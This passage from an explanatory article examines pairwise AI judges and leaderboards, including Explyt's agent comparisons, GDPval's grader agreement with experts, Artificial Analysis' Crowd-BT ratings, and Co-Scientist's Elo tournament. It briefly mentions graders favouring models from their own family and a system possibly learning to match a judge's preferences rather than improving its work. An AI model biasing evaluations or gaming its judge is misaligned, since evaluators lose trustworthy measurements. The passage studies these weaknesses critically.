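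Explyt tested for order effects by swapping the order of the two agents. On the end result, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.39 in one order and 0.35 in the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. The order effect is half the difference, or 0.02, and it never exceeded 0.04 on any dimension. Variation between runs looks like a bigger problem. When Explyt compared GLM-5.1 with itself, one side led by 0.20 on the end result, more than half of Opus's lead over Haiku. In five repeated runs of GLM-5.1, 16 of the 32 trajectories passed the formal checks in some runs and failed in others.

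With only 32 comparisons per dimension, such variation can hide a real difference or create a false one. The AgentLens paper reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro followed instructions significantly better than V4 Flash. But the full comparison in its appendix shows a lead of only 0.02, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 85% of the time.

There is little evidence that people would agree with the judge. Explyt's staff compared some pairs and had the impression that the judge agreed with them at least as often as they agreed with each other, but they give no figures and leave a formal study to future work. They also point out that long trajectories are exhausting to grade by hand, which is a reason to doubt the human verdicts but not evidence that the judge's are right.

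The judge's written explanations can be more useful than its scores. In one weekly test, a bug made an agent crash while running several tools at once. When the judge compared the agents on avoidable failures, its explanation mentioned the crash, but its score leaned towards the agent that had crashed, which had done better on most other points. A developer who read only the score could have missed the bug.

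### GDPval's grader and the experts it imitates

OpenAI has published figures on how often a pairwise judge agrees with professionals in the field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks involve producing work such as legal memos, spreadsheets and slide decks, and take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's files with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI then trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

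The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between two experts. Matching verdicts counted as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and verdicts where only one of the two called a tie as one half.

The 5-point gap understates how far the grader is from perfect. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, nobody declares a tie, and experts err independently. If experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with an expert about 82% of the time, more often than another expert would. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's grader is right about 74% of the time. These estimates are rough because some disagreements between experts are probably matters of taste with no right answer.

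Neither agreement rate corrects for chance, which matters when one side usually wins. GPT-4o scored only about 12% against the professionals, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. If that figure counts wins and ties, a grader that always picked the professional's work would have agreed with the experts on GPT-4o at least 88% of the time. The professional's work won 52.4% of comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, so the same grader would have agreed with the experts only that often. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the weaker models. Average agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader separates two strong models.

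The grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's own strong models, which Patwardhan and colleagues suspect is due to self-preference. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them, in some cases for lack of internet access.

A grader that agreed perfectly with the experts would still measure preference rather than correctness, because the experts' preferences combine accuracy with formatting. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in their comparisons and stood out for formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. With a new prompt to check both its facts and its layouts, GPT-5 stopped producing the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 points. Clients care about layout, so it was reasonable for the experts to reward it, but someone choosing a model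 to calculate payroll would want accuracy scored separately.

### How Artificial Analysis ranks models on the same tasks

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks on current models and compares the models with each other instead of with professionals. At first, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes, Gemini 3 Pro judged every pair. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with a panel of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, GDPval-AA v2.1:

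- Each model attempts every task once, with a code sandbox and web access, and submits files.
- A program first pairs the models evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. Later it favours pairs with similar ratings, as a Swiss schedule does.
- One judge, drawn from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, sees the task and the two anonymous submissions and picks the better one or a tie. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.
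- A Crowd-BT model, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for judges' mistakes, turns all the verdicts into ratings.

A single model from the panel decides each comparison. It receives the submitted files but not the trajectory, so it can't determine whether the agent calculated a figure or made it up unless the files show which.

In the usual form of the Crowd-BT model, a judge of quality η reports its true preference with probability η and the opposite otherwise. If the better submission deserves to win with probability p, it actually wins with probability

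ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

With η = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the observed win rate is 82%. The fit reverses this calculation, so it treats an observed win rate of 82% as a true one of 90% and widens the gap between the two ratings. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that running Elo scores depend heavily on the user's settings. Fitting all the verdicts together avoids this weakness. However, the model treats a judge's mistakes as random, so if a judge regularly favours models from its own family, the fit counts that bias as real strength.

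Artificial Analysis relies on anonymous submissions and the mixed panel to limit such favouritism, but publishes no measurement of it for GDPval-AA v2.1. It reports finding "minimal bias" in a check on its legal benchmark, but gives no figures. That benchmark uses a panel of three other models to mark criteria as passed or failed, so the result may not carry over to pairwise comparisons of general office work. Artificial Analysis also doesn't state in its description of GDPval-AA how often the current judges agree with experts, and the 65.7% agreement rate is for OpenAI's grader.

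A small bias could change the order at the top. On the late-November leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26. A 9-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. If the Claude judge picked Claude's work 6 percentage points too often, Claude's overall win rate would rise by 2 percentage points, because that judge decides about a third of the comparisons. This is equivalent to about 14 rating points against an equal opponent. Meta and Kimi rank high without a model on the panel, which suggests that any favouritism isn't overwhelming but doesn't rule out an effect of this size.

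### Ratings depend on the pool

A rating on this scale, like the comparisons behind it, doesn't show whether any of the work was usable. In the June version, a rating of 1000 stood for the professionals' own work, so each model's rating showed how it compared with them. According to systems-analysis.ru, Claude Fable 5 started at 1818 on that scale. Taken literally, that rating means the judges would prefer its work to a professional's 99% of the time, but only a new round of expert comparisons could test this. Version 2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so the ratings still show how models compare with each other, but no longer how they compare with professionals.

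Ratings can also move when the work hasn't changed. Suppose agent A wins 60% of its comparisons with agent B, which puts it 70 points ahead. Then agent C joins. It wins half its comparisons with A but loses 60% of those with B, perhaps because B's style looks better beside C's. If every pair meets equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit puts A only about 23 points ahead of B, though no verdict between A and B has changed. On the real leaderboard, systems-analysis.ru reports that Fable 5 had dropped from 1818 to about 1756 by July. The wiki attributes such drift to the growing numbers of models and comparisons, but doesn't separate the two effects.

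Artificial Analysis has since removed GDPval-AA from its main index. The index now gives 15% of its weight to AA-Briefcase, a set of longer office projects that combines pairwise judging with pass/fail criteria. Judges compare analysis and presentation separately, which partly addresses the problem of taste. But Artificial Analysis then converts the pass/fail results into simulated matches and merges everything into one rating, so readers need the pass rate itself to see how many requirements a model met.

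### Elo ranking of research hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses pairwise judging where the right answer may not exist yet. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of Gemini-based agents that propose research hypotheses, criticise them and enter them in a tournament. A ranking agent compares two hypotheses through a simulated scientific debate, and the results set their Elo scores. Other agents look for patterns in the wins and losses and use these patterns to write better hypotheses.

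Across 203 research goals, the best Elo score and the average of the top ten both rose as the system kept working. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign of improving quality, but acknowledge that the scores aren't based on independent ground truth. The rise is hard to interpret because later hypotheses draw on what won earlier comparisons, so scores would rise whether the system was producing better science or learning to match the judge's preferences.

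Gottweis and colleagues checked the scores against accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise sound reasoning when the facts needed to answer are already known, but it doesn't show that the judge can predict experiments. Two hypotheses can be equally well argued when only one is true, and whether a drug kills leukaemia cells may depend on biology that nobody has described.

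The comparison with experts adds little evidence. Specialists ranked the output of four systems on 11 research goals and preferred Co-Scientist's most, with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance could easily produce that difference.

Laboratory tests give better evidence about the hypotheses, but not about the ranking. Experts chose five of 30 top-ranked proposals for treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in tests. The system was also asked for drugs with no earlier evidence for this use, and one of the three tested, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against non-leukaemia control cells, but two other types were less sensitive to it than the control cells were. In a study of liver scarring, two of three proposed targets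 gave good results.

Six successes in 11 is encouraging for new research ideas, but experts picked the candidates from the top of the list, and nobody tested a comparison group from the bottom. The successes could therefore owe as much to the experts' choices, or to a generally good set of proposals, as to the Elo scores.

*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, uses its ratings only to decide which hypotheses to test first. A model compares hypotheses on four criteria, including how specific and testable they are, and the four hypotheses with the highest Elo scores in each round go forward. The system records its predictions before testing them against patient data, and it separately reports any results that point in the opposite direction. Testing a few low-rated hypotheses in each round would also show whether the judge chooses better than a random draw.
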